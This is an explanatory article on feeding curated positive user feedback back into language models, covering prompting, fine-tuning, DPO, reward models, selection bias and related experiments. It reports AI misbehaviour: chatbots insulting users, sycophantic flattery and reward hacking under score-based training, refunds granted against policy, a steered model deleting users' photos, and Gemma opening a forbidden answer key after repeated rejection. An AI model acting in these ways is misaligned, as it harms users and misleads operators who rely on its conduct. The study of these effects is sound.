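# Feeding positive user feedback back into a language model to change its behaviour: methods, effects and risks

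## What it means to feed kind comments back to a model

Curated positive feedback is praise, thanks or high ratings from users that someone has selected to give to a language model, the kind of program that writes replies in ChatGPT and many companies' customer chats. If a model turns hostile and starts to insult, threaten or belittle users, a company might collect comments from customers who had a good experience and feed them back to the model, hoping it will act more like the assistant those customers describe.

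Feeding kind comments back to a model can mean at least four things, which change the model in very different ways. An invented shop can illustrate the differences. Its online assistant answers questions about sizes and deliveries well, but it sometimes becomes hostile in disputes over refunds. When a woman writes that her coat arrived torn, for example, the assistant calls her a liar. The shop also has a folder of kind comments from other customers, such as "Thank you, you were so patient with me."

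### What companies have done about hostile chatbots

Searches of the web, the news and research papers in October 2026 found no company that had used kind customer comments to counter a model's hostile replies, and no trial that had measured the result. Claims about this remedy therefore rest on how models work in general and on experiments with similar methods.

Companies whose chatbots misbehaved in public have used blunter measures. In 2023 the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine Bing reportedly told a user, "You have not been a good user. I have been a good chatbot". The Verge's *AI search engines are not your friends* quotes this line alongside the chatbot's attacks on a journalist who had written about its mistakes. Microsoft capped conversations at five exchanges each and chats at fifty a day, according to the blog Business Communication and Character. The parcel firm DPD switched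 off the AI part of its customer chat in January 2024, after the chatbot swore at a customer and described DPD as the worst delivery firm in the world. Miller (2024), in *Customer service chatbot gets foul-mouthed and calls its own company "useless"*, recounts that the customer had asked for the swearing and the exaggerated hatred of DPD, so the case is a poor example of hostility.

Mint's *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'* reported in February 2026 that the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths had removed lines in which its AI assistant, Olive, talked about its "mother". The company gave customer feedback as the reason, though that feedback was hardly kind. Staff appear to have written those lines as scripts years earlier, so Woolworths only had to delete text, not retrain a model.

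### Context and weights

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. To write a reply, the software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights and its context. The weights are billions of numbers set during training, and they normally stay fixed while the model answers customers. The context is the text the model receives before it answers: the shop's instructions, any stored memories and the conversation so far.

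Kind comments can reach a model through its context or its training data, and public talk about manners towards chatbots tends to blur the two. In 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the model Claude, barred users from sustained and needless cruelty towards its models. Yishan Wong, a former head of Reddit, then wrote that a bullied Claude "will learn from cruelty", as NDTV's *Can You Hurt AI By Being Cruel?* reports. Within one chat, Claude learns from cruelty only in the sense that the abuse is in its context. NDTV cites Rosie Campbell of Eleos AI Research, an organisation that studies the possible welfare of AI systems, for the point that a memory feature can carry traces of the abuse into the same user's later chats. The abuse doesn't affect other people's chats unless the company puts the conversation into its training data. TechRadar's *Anthropic bans 'needless abusive or cruel behavior'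 towards Claude* mentions a theory on Reddit that Anthropic wanted politer training data, but adds that there is no hard evidence for it.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of chosen examples, which changes its weights. It is a common step in making a customer chatbot. *Optimus* (2025), a paper on preventing toxic replies while fine-tuning, describes how developers fine-tune a general model on conversations from one line of work, such as customer support. They can update every weight or use LoRA, a technique that needs fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones.

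### Four routes for the same comment

Suppose the dispute over the torn coat had gone well. The assistant apologised and started the refund, and the customer wrote, "Thank you, you were so patient with me." The shop could use that chat in any of these ways:

- (a) It pastes the comment into the context, so that the model reads it before answering the next customer.
- (b) It fine-tunes the model on the comment itself, as text to predict.
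- (c) It fine-tunes the model on the apology that earned the comment, as text to imitate.
- (d) It treats the comment as a score, trains a second model to forecast that score for any reply, and then trains the assistant to produce replies with high forecasts.

Pasting comments into the context takes the fewest resources of these methods and is the easiest to undo, because the weights stay the same and any effect ends when the shop deletes the comments. OpenAI's *Context Engineering for Personalization*, a guide for developers, already describes a similar method. It advises keeping structured notes on preferences, constraints and earlier outcomes, and inserting only the notes that matter at that moment. A shop could store its kind comments the same way and add some of them to the context whenever a customer mentions a refund.

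Some effect is likely, since small cues in the context can shift what a model writes. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked five assistants of the time to comment on arguments, poems and solutions to maths problems. When they added a line such as "I really like the argument", the assistants commented more positively on the same text. Hostile tone can carry over too. 24tv.ua's *Дослідження* ("Study"), a Ukrainian article of April 2026 that relays The Guardian, reports that Vittorio Tantucci of Lancaster University and a colleague fed ChatGPT pieces of real arguments and its replies grew harsher, in some tests to the point of personal insults and threats. Other linguists warned against reading too much into this. Dan McIntyre pointed out that the aggressive replies came only under specific conditions, where the researchers had given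 the model an explicit context. Neither experiment closely matches the shop's problem, because neither team showed other people's thanks to a model that was already hostile.

The effect also depends on how much of the chat the shop pastes in. The comment alone shows that somebody found the assistant patient, but the whole chat includes an example of a patient reply to a refund complaint. Models tend to repeat the stored examples that most resemble the current request, including any mistakes in them.

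### Training on comments and training on praised replies

Routes (b) and (c) use the same training objective with different target text. Training adjusts the weights to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\log \pi_\theta\left(y_{i,t}\mid x_i,\, y_{i,<t}\right)$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $N$ for the number of training examples. In example $i$, $y_i$ is the target text that should follow the text $x_i$. The target has $T_i$ tokens; $y_{i,t}$ is its $t$-th token and $y_{i,<t}$ is everything before that token. The probability that the model assigns to a token, given the text before it, is written $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \cdot)$, with the token on the left of the bar and the text on the right. Tokens that the model considers less likely add more to the sum. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69,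 and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6.

If the shop trains the model to imitate praised replies, $x$ is the customer's complaint and $y$ is the apology. Each training step makes the model more likely to answer that complaint with that apology. Since the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to one, other answers, including insults, become less likely, though the formula doesn't target insults specifically.

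If the shop trains on the comments, $x$ is the whole chat including the apology, and $y$ is "Thank you, you were so patient with me." Each training step makes the model more likely to predict a grateful customer after a patient apology. The loss doesn't include the probability of answering a complaint with an insult. A kind comment is a customer's judgement of a reply rather than an example of one, so training directly on it teaches the model to write the customer's side of the conversation.

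Training on kind user comments can still shift the assistant's own manner, but only indirectly. The same weights produce both sides of the chat, so training on warm text may make everything the model writes warmer. It may also have no such effect, or the model may start to open its replies with effusive thanks, especially if the developer trains on comments without the preceding chat to show who is speaking. No published study seems to have measured which of these happens to a hostile model.

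A model that predicts kind comments well does hold useful information, because it has learned which replies tend to earn them. Bayes' rule shows how the shop could get at it:

$$P(y \mid x, k) = \frac{P(k \mid x, y)\,P(y \mid x)}{P(k \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the complaint, $y$ a reply and $k$ the event that a kind comment follows. The left side is the probability of each reply among chats that end in a kind comment, and the shop wants replies of that sort. Training on comments teaches the model the first factor on the right, $P(k \mid x, y)$. To use it, the shop would have to generate several replies and keep the one most likely to earn thanks, or put a "kind comment follows" label in front of the praised replies during training and show the model the same label when real customers write in. The labelling method is a form of imitation because its training targets include the replies themselves.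 Work by Meta's researchers on BlenderBot, which used how warmly people replied to the chatbot, falls somewhere between these designs.

### Training on comparisons

Imitation has no way to mark a reply as bad. For that, developers use preference pairs: two replies to the same prompt, of which someone has marked one as better. In the shop's case the prompt is the complaint about the coat, the better reply is the apology and the worse one is the accusation of lying. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on such pairs by minimising

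$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs, $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the better reply and $y_l$ is the worse one. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this training, so each fraction is the factor by which training has changed a reply's probability. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The developer chooses $\beta$, a positive number. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the original because a smaller change is enough to lower the loss.

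At the start both fractions equal 1, so their logarithms are 0 and the loss for each pair is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the apology and halves that of the insult, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the number inside $\sigma$ rises to about 0.14 and the loss falls to 0.63. The loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms, so it would also fall if both replies became less likely, as long as the insult's probability fell by a larger factor.

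DPO trains on pairs of replies, one better and one worse, but each customer saw only one reply and liked it. Someone at the shop has to supply a worse reply for each pair, either by taking one from a chat that went wrong or by writing one.

### Training on praise as a score

The route that large developers know best turns approval into a number. They first train a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and a reply and predicts how people would rate the reply. Then they train the assistant to produce replies that score highly. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, give the goal as the highest expected reward, and note that developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. Written out in full, with the penalty, training looks for the weights that maximise

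$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The outer average is over prompts $x$, and the inner one is over replies $y$ that the assistant writes. The reward model, with weights $\phi$, gives each reply the score $r_\phi(x,y)$. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))$ over the assistant's replies. It is zero when the new model matches the original and increases as they differ more. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly that difference is penalised.

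Unlike imitation, which needs a good reply to copy, this method has the assistant generate its own replies and makes the high-scoring ones more likely, including replies no customer has seen. In theory, the optimal model gives each reply a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r_\phi(x,y)/\beta}$, which is its original probability multiplied by a factor that increases with its score. For example, the shop's original model might answer refund complaints with an insult 20% of the time, a plain polite reply 75% of the time and effusive flattery 5% of the time. The reward model might score these replies 0, 1 and 2 respectively, because flattered customers write the warmest comments.

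| Penalty $\beta$ | Insult | Plain polite reply | Flattery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 20% | 75% | 5% |
| 1 | 8% | 78% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 65% | 32% |
| 0.25 | 0.1% | 22% | 78% |

As the penalty weakens, the insults nearly disappear, and by the last row flattery has replaced most of the plain replies. If the shop judged its success by counting insults, it would pick that row.

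The scores in the table are invented, but there is evidence for the worry about flattery. Flattery is a form of sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them or agreeing with them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of replies that people had compared for helpfulness, had GPT-4 describe each pair using 23 features, and fitted a statistical model to see which features predicted people's preferences. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive, although the raters also favoured truthful replies, other things equal. The raters were crowd-workers choosing between two answers. Customers who write thank-you notes are a different group, but they probably care at least as much about being pleased. Training on scores also risks reward hacking, where the model learns to raise its score in ways the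 designers did not want, and feedback poisoning, where people give ratings to plant something in the model.

### Who leaves kind comments

Whichever route the shop takes, it works from the chats that produced kind comments, which are not a fair sample of all its chats. Statisticians call the resulting distortion selection bias. For example, again with invented numbers, 5,000 of the shop's 100,000 chats could be refund disputes, with the assistant turning hostile in 1,000 of them.

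| Type of chat | Chats | Share with a kind comment | Chats in the curated set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything except refund disputes | 95,000 | 4% | 3,800 |
| Refund disputes, polite assistant | 4,000 | 1% | 40 |
| Refund disputes, hostile assistant | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 |
| All | 100,000 | | 3,841 |

Disputes, where the assistant needs correcting, make up 5% of the shop's chats but only about 1% of the curated set (41 of 3,841).

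Imitation training on this set could still reduce hostility in principle. Only one of the 41 praised dispute replies is hostile, so a model that copied the set perfectly would be hostile in 2.4% of disputes instead of 20%. But 99% of the training examples come from chats where the assistant already behaved well, so training can lower the average loss on questions about sizes and deliveries while barely changing how the model handles disputes. The set is nearly useless for DPO without additions, because it contains only one hostile reply to use as the worse reply in a pair.

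Another difficulty with scoring is how to interpret the 96,159 chats that drew no kind comment. Those customers may have disliked the reply, or they may have been satisfied and closed the window without commenting. Wang and colleagues, who work with signals such as whether a user copies a reply, write the observed signal as a product, $Y = Y^{*}\cdot T$. $Y^{*}$ is 1 if the user liked the reply, $T$ is 1 if the user is inclined to act on it, and the company sees only $Y$. The shop's 1% for polite disputes could mean that 80% of those customers were content and 1.25% of the content ones wrote in, or that 20% were content and 5% of them did. The shop can't tell these cases apart by counting comments, and they call for opposite responses. Wang and colleagues train separate estimators for liking and for the inclination to act. They report better reward models, though on public datasets in which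 they simulated the missing feedback.

Real rates of praise can be far lower than the shop's 4%. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that about 0.1% of messages from Meta's AI chatbot received a heart reaction, and that the hearts clustered in chats about bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing. The paper's reward model also sometimes gave correct refusals low scores, since people seldom react warmly to being refused. A shop that has to refuse refunds outside its returns policy should expect the same problem. Customers who get their money say thank you more often, whether or not the policy allowed the refund, so training on their thanks would push the assistant towards granting refunds.

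The usual fix is to reweight the feedback by topic. If disputes are 5% of chats but 1% of the feedback, the shop can count each dispute about 4.7 times. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback for Large Language Model Quality*, build on this method to estimate how good a deployed model is. In its basic form, their estimate is $\bar{Q} = \sum_c \pi_c q_c$, where $\pi_c$ is the share of all interactions that belong to topic $c$ and $q_c$ is the share of positive feedback within that topic. The estimate assumes that, within a topic, whether a chat draws feedback is unrelated to whether it went well, which they call a strong assumption. The shop's disputes violate it badly, because a polite reply is ten times as likely as a hostile one to draw a kind comment. Reweighting restores disputes to 5% of the set, but the ratio of polite to hostile replies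 within them is still 40 to 1, when the true ratio is 4 to 1.

Morandi and Viswanathan drop the assumption in a more elaborate version, which adds what the operator knows about how often thumbs-up arrive and how far thumbs-down outnumber them. In simulations on a public dataset, with GPT-4's scores standing in for the truth, that version's estimates of quality were off by 4 to 13 percentage points, compared with 25 to 43 for a plain average of the feedback and 22 to 33 for their statistical models without the operator's knowledge. A shop that discards its complaints and keeps only the kind comments loses that knowledge too. Even a perfect estimate of how often the assistant turns hostile would not give the shop another example of how to answer the woman with the torn coat.

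## Praise and criticism placed in the prompt

*Contextual Effects of Emotionally Valenced Feedback Prompts on LLM Response Style* (Skierkowska, Kurowski and colleagues, 2026), a Polish pilot study, is the closest experiment to pasting the shop's thank-you notes into the context. The researchers praised or criticised three models partway through a chat and compared their answers before and after.

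### Praise partway through a chat

The researchers wrote 20 feedback messages and 42 everyday questions in Polish, such as how to fix a leaking tap or what the symptoms of lactose intolerance are. Ten of the messages were short and warm and contained no instructions ("Great answer! Keep it up!"). The other ten were mildly critical and hinted at what to do differently ("Check the facts before answering!"). GPT-4o mini, Mistral Small 24B Instruct and Phi-4 each answered the questions, received feedback as the next message and answered again.

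The team measured the number of words, words per sentence, syllables per word, the type-token ratio (different words divided by total words) and the Jaccard similarity between the two answers. Jaccard similarity is the number of words the answers share divided by the number of different words in both together, so 1 means an identical vocabulary and 0 means no word in common. Length gave the clearest results:

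| Model | Change in length after praise | Change in length after criticism |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | −39 words | −29 words |
| Mistral Small | +24 words | +42 words |
| Phi-4 | −52 words | −18 words |

All six changes were statistically significant, but their direction depended on the model. GPT-4o mini and Phi-4 wrote less after either praise or criticism, while Mistral wrote more. The effects of praise and criticism on Mistral didn't differ significantly on any measure. The study had no neutral condition, such as a user replying "OK, go on", so part of each change may come from adding another turn to the chat.

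Tone may still matter somewhat. GPT-4o mini's answers after praise differed from its answers after criticism in length, syllables per word and Jaccard similarity. Phi-4's differed in syllables per word and Jaccard similarity. But the criticism also included instructions, such as to check facts, which may have caused these differences. Skierkowska and colleagues acknowledge this and treat praise as the cleaner test.

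Fifty people also compared answers from before and after the feedback. After praise, 56% of their judgements favoured the later answer, 29% favoured the earlier one and 15% found no difference. After criticism, the figures were 52%, 29% and 19%. People preferred the later answer by nearly the same margin in both cases, so these ratings are weak evidence that praise in particular improves answers. The statistical test also treated every judgement as independent, although each person gave about five.

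The study differs considerably from the shop's situation. Its models were already answering harmless questions politely, and the praise came from the same user about the answer just given, whereas the shop would show its model praise from other users about other chats. Skierkowska and colleagues didn't assess safety or factual accuracy, so we can't tell from their results whether praise makes a hostile model safer or a polite one less reliable.

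### Polite and rude questions

Accuracy is easier to test, because a researcher can ask the same question in several tones and check the answer. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) added different openings to 50 multiple-choice questions in maths, science and history. One very polite opening was "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" and one very rude opening was "Hey gofer, figure this out." Over ten runs, GPT-4o averaged 80.8% after the very polite openings and 84.8% after the very rude ones. The result led to headlines such as Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy*, in Fortune, though the gap amounts to two questions out of 50.

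The earlier result didn't hold up well. When Dobariya and Kumar (2026) repeated the original 50 questions in a larger paper, also called *Mind Your Tone*, GPT-4o scored 82.2% with the very polite openings and 82.6% with the very rude ones. They also gave four models 570 questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions in 57 subjects. For this test they added threats and flattery, such as "You are the smartest and most knowledgeable one I have known." The table gives average accuracy in per cent for five of the seven tones.

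| Model | Flattering | Very polite | Neutral | Very rude | Threatening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 80.8 | 81.0 | 81.3 | 81.2 | 79.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.8 | 90.0 | 89.4 | 90.0 | 90.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 60.5 | 72.6 | 70.9 | 67.0 | 64.2 |
| GPT-5 nano | 78.1 | 80.3 | 82.4 | 78.0 | 71.2 |

The flattery column is the most relevant to the shop, because the pasted thank-you notes also praise the model. With flattery, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored about ten percentage points lower and GPT-5 nano about four points lower, while the other two models showed no significant change. The comparison is loose, because the flattering openings praised the model's intelligence (one said it was "never wrong"), while the shop's customers praise its patience. Still, a shop that runs its assistant on a small, cheap model should check that answers about sizes and deliveries stay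 correct after it adds the comments.

Other experiments are just as mixed. Dobariya and Kumar summarise a 2024 study by Yin and colleagues, in which very rude prompts made GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B less accurate, but GPT-4 scored 76.5% with very rude prompts and 75.8% with the politest ones. They also cite *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025), where neutral or very friendly prompts generally did better than very rude ones, with significant differences in some humanities tasks. Ordinary politeness seems to have a small effect on accuracy, and the direction varies by model.

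### Insults in real complaints

Searchable, an AI company, looked at more than 8 million messages people sent to AI tools over a year. According to TechRadar's *Swearing at ChatGPT or Claude?*, chatbots fixed the problem in their next reply 35% of the time when users complained without swearing or insults, and 24% of the time when they swore or insulted the chatbot.

This is a correlation, and people may swear more at problems that are harder to fix. Suppose that chatbots fix 55% of easy problems and 5% of hard ones, whether or not the user insults them. If 60% of civil complaints and 38% of insulting ones concern easy problems, chatbots will fix the problem in 35% of civil complaints and 24% of insulting ones. These invented figures reproduce Searchable's result even though the insults have no effect.

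Insulting complaints may also come later in a chat, after the easy fixes have failed, or contain fewer useful details, such as "this is rubbish" instead of "the date is wrong". Dobariya and Kumar avoided this problem by asking the same questions in every tone, which Searchable couldn't do with messages people had already sent. Searchable is also a commercial firm publishing its own report, and TechRadar doesn't explain how the firm decided that a reply had fixed a problem. Even if the insults did cause the gap, the comparison is with civil complaints, so it doesn't show what effect adding praise would have.

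### Continuing in kind

Tone effects are usually explained by how language models learn. A model trained on text by many kinds of writers can predict the next words better if it picks up what sort of person is speaking, and it can then continue as that person would. In the blog post *Do not yell at the language model*, the engineer Goedecke describes the model as having a rough persona that training largely fixes but conversation can still shift a little. In this account, the model's own earlier messages also influence the persona, so a visible mistake makes further mistakes more likely. Amanda Askell of Anthropic has given a related account of models that come to expect criticism.

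The idea has a simple mathematical form:

$$P(y\mid c)=\sum_{s}P(s\mid c)\,P(y\mid s,c)$$

Here $c$ is the context, $y$ is a possible reply and $s$ is a type of speaker, such as a patient shop assistant or a hostile one. The context affects the reply partly by changing $P(s\mid c)$, the probability of each type of speaker.

Suppose the shop's model starts a refund dispute with a weight of 80% on the patient speaker and 20% on the hostile one. The shop then adds a thank-you note that is three times as likely to appear with a patient assistant as with a hostile one. The odds of patient to hostile rise from 4:1 to 12:1, so the hostile weight falls to about 8%. But suppose the model has already called the customer a liar, and a hostile speaker is fifty times as likely to say that as a patient one. The hostile weight is then 93% without the note and 81% with it.

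No one has shown that models carry out this calculation, and the numbers are made up. If this account is roughly right, though, kind comments should help most before a chat has gone wrong. Once the model has insulted someone, removing the insult from the context should do more than adding praise. Goedecke gives similar advice about mistakes, based on argument rather than experiment. He recommends correcting them calmly and moving on, starting a new chat, or going back to the point before the mistake and editing the user's message.

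Of the studies here, only Tantucci's Lancaster experiment measured hostile replies to the person in the conversation, and it used hostile input. Tantucci and his colleague Jonathan Culpeper fed ChatGPT real arguments from five filmed disputes over parking spaces and compared its replies with what the humans had said. ChatGPT grew insulting. According to Lancaster University's *AI can give as good as it gets ... or better*, it often used sarcasm to return an insult without openly breaking its rules. The researchers concluded that the memory built up during the conversation had overridden the model's trained politeness.

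That fits the speaker explanation, but the researchers had asked ChatGPT to take part in an argument, and a model that plays a part well would produce some insults. ChatGPT was several times ruder than the person it replaced, although Euronews (2026) reports that it was less impolite than the humans overall. OpenAI told Euronews that the conversations used GPT-4o, a model it no longer offers. When TechRadar's reporter told Claude and ChatGPT that she hated them, and then swore at them, their replies stayed calm. Her informal test used only a few messages, so it doesn't rule out escalation in a long argument.

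Another weakness of the speaker explanation is that it can fit nearly any result. A model that answers insults with insults is continuing as someone in a fight, while one that answers with grovelling apologies is continuing as a servile assistant. Dobariya and Kumar propose instead that tone changes how much reasoning a model puts into an answer. They call this speculative, though in early tests Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's response times varied by as much as 40% across tones. The experiments so far can't distinguish between these explanations.

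### States inside the model

Another possibility is that hostile messages put a model into an internal state that then affects what it does. *Be Nice to Your Chatbot* (Nautilus, 2026) describes two preprints along these lines and concludes that preventing abuse of chatbots may be a safety issue. The first is *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026). The article doesn't name the second, but its description fits *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026). Neither preprint's argument depends on models being conscious.

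Tagliabue and colleagues worked with activations, the numbers that a model computes inside itself as it reads. They recorded them for sentences about pain, from injury to humiliation, and for control sentences about things such as fear, anger or trains. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction:

$$v=\bar{h}_{\text{pain}}-\bar{h}_{\text{control}}$$

The $\bar{h}$ terms are the average activations for each group of sentences. After removing patterns that were already prominent in the control sentences, the researchers had a "pain" direction for each of 25 models. They could measure how strongly a conversation activated that direction, or add it to the activations while a model was writing (steering).

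The main behavioural test steered fine-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 and offered them two buttons. One deleted the user's poems and photos of their children, and the other did nothing. The 32-billion-parameter model chose deletion 75% of the time with the pain direction added, 13% of the time with a random direction of the same strength, and never without steering.

The results don't support Nautilus's claim that the model harmed users "to escape" its simulated pain. The model chose the harmful button less often, 55% of the time, when the button was also labelled as relieving pain. When the researchers offered relief without harming anyone, the steered model took it 56% of the time, compared with 86% for the unsteered one. Steering seems to have weakened the model's avoidance of harm without making it seek relief.

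A shop can only change the text its model reads, so the tests without steering are more relevant. Tagliabue and colleagues used 140 conversations in which a user insulted, dismissed or gaslit the model. The model chose the deletion button in none of 560 trials, but deletion is an extreme option, and the model might still have chosen milder harms.

They also measured how text affected the pain direction. On a scale where the average across their conversations was 0, harm aimed at the model scored +0.43 and ordinary conversations scored −0.35. Sixty sentences of praise, compassion and validation scored −0.03, so praise was not the opposite of abuse on this measure. Nobody has shown that the pain direction drives hostile replies. Even if it does, these scores give no reason to expect kind comments to reduce such replies more than neutral text would.

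Jhaveri and colleagues got their main result from text alone. They used Gemma 3 27B, a Google model that other researchers had seen become distressed when users repeatedly rejected its answers. In one test, they rejected its answers to ordinary requests four times. Another model rated the frustration in its last reply from 0 to 10, and the average was 4.6, compared with 0.3 in matching chats without rejections. After seven rejections, Gemma misbehaved in 65% of trials that gave it the chance, compared with 49% after seven neutral messages. Almost all of the increase came from opening an answer key it had been told not to read.

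Gemma's frustration mostly took the form of apologies for its "repeated failures", so this isn't evidence about insults to users. Its recovery is more relevant to the shop. After one neutral message, without any praise, the frustration in Gemma's replies fell to almost nothing, although its answers to a questionnaire about negative feelings remained worse than normal. Jhaveri and colleagues didn't test whether praise would have worked better. They studied one model, with twelve scenarios for each type of frustrating conversation. Steering the model towards desperation didn't increase misbehaviour, so the causal role of the internal state is uncertain.

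Other experiments suggest that such states can affect choices without appearing in the text. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) kept every visible word the same and changed only the internal calculations saved from earlier text. Making that hidden state more positive or negative changed the models' choices, with larger shifts having larger effects. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), adding a pain direction made a model much more likely to press harmful buttons, but the model named pain in only 2.0% of its reports, compared with 4.6% when it read the same transcripts without the added direction. Asking an assistant how it is doing would therefore be a poor way for the shop to monitor it.

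### What memory carries into later chats

If a memory feature can carry traces of abuse into a user's later chats, it could carry kind comments over too. But the best study of long-term context measured agreement with the user and didn't test whether hostility or warmth persisted.

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 people use a chatbot for two weeks, sending about 90 messages each on average. The researchers then asked five models for advice on personal conflicts, giving the models no context, a participant's real conversations, a short memory profile summarising that participant, or artificial conversations unrelated to the participant. Another model judged whether each reply told the user they had done anything wrong.

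Memory profiles increased excessive agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. People's real conversations made Llama 4 Scout 25% more agreeable, but their profiles didn't change it significantly. Neither significantly changed GPT-5.1. Even the artificial conversations made Llama 4 Scout 15% more agreeable and Gemini 2.5 Pro 9%. In Zewe's MIT news article *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Jain suggests that the length of a conversation may sometimes matter more than its content.

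The participants were American college students, and nobody had selected their conversations for kindness, so the study can't show how saved thank-you notes would affect an assistant. It does suggest a test for the shop, using a complaint from a customer who tore his coat himself and wants a refund. The shop could give its assistant the complaint with no memories, with neutral memories of the same length, and with the kind comments, then count the assistant's insults and the refunds it grants against shop policy.

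## BlenderBot: learning from how warmly people replied

A company can also use people's reactions to past replies to choose new ones, instead of adding kind comments to the context. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, tried this with BlenderBot, a chatbot that Meta opened to the public in 2022. They looked at what each person wrote next instead of asking for ratings, and in some versions took a warm answer as a sign that the bot's reply had been good.

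### From the next message to a better reply

The researchers started with public, anonymised conversations from August 2022 to January 2023, which contained 3.1 million messages from the bot and as many from people. They labelled each bot message good or bad according to the person's next message, and they tried several signals:

- Any answer: the person wrote back instead of leaving.
- Length: the person wrote at least 5 words, or at least 20 in a stricter version.
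- Sentiment: a program trained on tweets classed the answer as positive (or, in a looser version, as positive or neutral), and it had at least 5 words.
- Joy: another program chose "joy" from seven options, including anger, sadness and neutral, and the answer had at least 5 words.

The five-word minimum was set because the programs handled very short messages poorly. It also meant that "Thanks, perfect!" counted against the bot's reply, as an insult would.

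For each signal, the team then trained a classifier to predict the label from the conversation so far and the bot's message, without seeing the person's reply. On a test set where guessing would be right half the time, the joy classifier was right 67.5% of the time and the 20-word classifier 76.1%. The researchers also tried to predict the length of the rest of the conversation, but accuracy stayed below 60%, so they dropped that signal and tested the length of the next message instead.

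Finally, BlenderBot wrote 20 candidate replies to each conversation, and the software kept the one with the highest score:

$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_{y\in\{y_1,\dots,y_{20}\}} r_\phi(x,y)$$

Here $x$ is the conversation and $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the classifier's estimate of how likely reply $y$ is to get the wanted kind of answer. BlenderBot's weights never changed. This is the method suggested for the shop, based on Bayes' rule. But the classifiers learned from cold and angry answers as well as warm ones, and a shop that keeps only its kind comments has no cold or angry ones to train on.

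### Warm answers and long answers

Five crowdworkers compared each selected reply with BlenderBot's ordinary one and picked whichever was more sensible, engaging and friendly. The lead in the table is the percentage of comparisons the selected reply won minus the percentage the ordinary reply won. GPT-3.5 judged whether replies were unfriendly or controversial.

| Reply chosen | Lead (points) | Unfriendly | Controversial |
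| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BlenderBot's ordinary reply | – | 9.0% | 17.0% |
| Most probable of the 20 | +3.0 | 7.0% | 16.0% |
| Likeliest to get any answer | −1.0 | 12.5% | 24.5% |
| Likeliest to get 5 words or more | +5.0 | 9.5% | 19.0% |
| Likeliest to get 20 words or more | +12.0* | 12.5% | 17.0% |
| Likeliest to get a positive or neutral answer | +8.5 | 6.0% | 13.0% |
| Likeliest to get a positive answer | +6.5 | 6.0% | 9.5% |
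| Likeliest to get a joyful answer | +9.5* | 6.0% | 8.5% |

*Statistically significant at the 5% level.

Selecting chatbot replies that people answered warmly made unfriendly and controversial replies less common. Selecting replies that got any answer made both more common. Selecting replies that got an answer of 20 words or more made unfriendly replies more common but didn't change the rate of controversial ones.

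Each rate appears to come from 200 replies, so the fall in unfriendliness from 9% to 6% is a fall from 18 replies to 12, which could easily be chance. Picking the most probable candidate, which uses no feedback from people, reduced the number to 14. There is stronger evidence of a difference between signals, with 12 unfriendly replies when selecting for joy and 25 when selecting for any answer. Selecting for joy also halved the controversial replies, from 34 to 17. In a rough test that treats the replies as independent, gaps that large would arise by chance about 2.5% and 1% of the time, respectively, although the study made many such comparisons.

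GPT-3.5's judgements are another weak point. Pang and colleagues compared them with their own on 50 replies for each trait and found over 90% agreement. But if 9% of replies are unfriendly, always answering "no" would be right 91% of the time. "Unfriendly" also covered fairly mild rudeness, such as "Whatever. keep doing you", one of the examples the researchers gave GPT-3.5.

Crowdworkers most preferred the replies from the method that selected for long answers, but one in eight of those replies was unfriendly. A company that tracked only overall preference would have chosen length as its signal, which seems to make unfriendliness worse.

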